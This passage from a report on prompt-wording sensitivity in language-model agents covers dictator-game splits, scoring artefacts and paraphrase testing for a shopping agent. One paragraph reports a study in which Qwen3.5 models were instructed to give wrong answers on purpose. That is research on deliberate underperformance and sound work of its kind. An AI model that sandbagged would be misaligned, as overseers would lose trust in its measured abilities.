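The dictator game shows more clearly how models differ. One player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give another player, who has no say. People give away about 28% on average. Einwiller and colleagues had eight models divide $10 and other amounts, running each of their ten wordings ten times.

Most models usually split the money equally. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku rarely did otherwise, whatever the wording, amount or currency. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 Mini were erratic, and Mixtral was less so. Gemini gave away far more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" than when it called it "Bitcoin", although both names refer to the same currency.

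These models are older, so the ranking is little help in choosing one now. The published charts also pool the ten wordings with the ten runs of each, so they don't show how much of Gemini's spread came from the wording and how much from chance. The currency comparison is better evidence because it used the same ten instructions with both names.

### Could the scoring be at fault?

Some apparent sensitivity to wording may come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an agent picks the cheaper headphones 80% of the time under each of two wordings, but under the second, a quarter of its answers give the product's name instead of its letter. A scoring program that accepts only letters would record 60% for the second wording, and the researcher would wrongly report a 20-point effect.

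Several of the studies above are open to this objection. Kozachek and Srivastava counted a run as asking for an instruction if the agent's reasoning matched a list of phrases, so part of Qwen's swing from 0% to 100% could be a change in its wording. In the dictator game, each model converted its own free-text answers into numbers, and the researchers dropped any it couldn't convert, so an erratic result could come from the conversion instead of the decision.

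Rigid scoring does not explain every effect of wording, though. Farajidizaji and Raina told Qwen3.5 models to give wrong answers on purpose. Formatting, capitalization and length can all cause errors when a program scores free text, so they avoided it. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the model's probabilities for the four answer letters and took the highest, so every answer was valid. The wording of the instruction still mattered, most of all for models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. However, this method assigns a letter even when the model would have written something else, so it may not match what an agent would do when it writes freely.

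Feng and colleagues cite an early paper on prompt formatting, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar and colleagues, 2023), as one reason for testing their own prompts. The paper is still a reason to run such a test, but it predates most of the models in these studies and is weak evidence of how large the effect of formatting will be in a 2026 model.

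For a shopping agent, the simplest protection is to score what it did, because the contents of the cart are the same however the agent describes them. But if another program has to read the agent's reply, the operator should count an unexpected format as a failure.

### What the stable results have in common

Differences between models have the best support because the models were compared on the same prompts. Sign agreement in the epidemiology simulation was 93% for DeepSeek and 57% for GPT-OSS. But DeepSeek's identical zeros show that stability isn't always good.

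Having the agent pick from a fixed list also seems to help. When Mao and colleagues asked the models directly whether two things, such as homelessness and overdose, rise together, GPT-OSS gave the same answer under both wordings for 87.5% of the pairs, compared with 57% when it had to generate behavior. But a fixed list is not enough by itself. The values questionnaire and the advice questions both had fixed answers, and answers to the questionnaire still varied more.

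A strong goal might also make an agent's behavior less sensitive to rewording, but evidence for this is missing. Kozachek and Srivastava reworded only the prompts that assigned no task, not the request for a summary, so their results can't show whether agents with a clear task would have behaved more consistently.

Whether a result survived rewording depended partly on what was measured. Claims about direction or type of output survived more often than exact rates, and totals changed less than the individual answers behind them.

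Many of these results fit the idea that a change of wording matters most when nothing else settles the decision, as when an agent has no task or homelessness has almost no effect on an outcome. A badge in the logit model works the same way. The results of Farajidizaji and Raina also fit, because the models most sensitive to wording were those at the sizes where Qwen3.5 shifts from ignoring the odd instruction to following it. No study has tested this idea directly, and DeepSeek's unstable results for public injecting count against it.

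If an agent fails a paraphrase test, for example by choosing differently when "buy" is changed to "purchase", it probably has no firm basis for choosing. Adding a criterion to the prompt may help more than searching for the perfect verb.

### Choosing a wording and testing it again

If an operator tries several wordings and reports the score of the best one, that score will usually be too high. Suppose ten wordings all lead to the right purchase 60% of the time, and the operator runs each one 50 times. By luck alone, the best of the ten will score about 71% on average. The operator should test the chosen wording again in new runs, preferably with new products, and report only that result.

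The test should also use the same system as the eventual users. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations by AI systems, sent identical questions to ChatGPT moments apart, through its ordinary interface and through the connection that programs use (the API). On average, the two sets of answers shared only 12% of the websites they displayed as sources, and in 61% of cases they shared none. The products that AI systems recommended also varied between repeated observations. The results of a paraphrase test run through the API therefore may not match what a person using the app will get.

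For Sarah's headphones, the operator could write five versions of the prompt with the $5 rate and repeat the earlier test with each one. These tests would use only the $8 and $12 price differences and put the badge on the wrong pair in half the runs. With 50 runs of each combination, that makes 5 × 2 × 2 × 50 = 1,000 runs.

If the agent buys the right pair about equally often under all five versions, the operator can use any of them. If one version does much worse, the operator should first rerun it to rule out chance, then look for a word that changed the criterion, such as "affordable". If the results still differ, the operator can have a program calculate the trade-off and give the agent the answer, so the purchase no longer depends on how the agent reads the rule.
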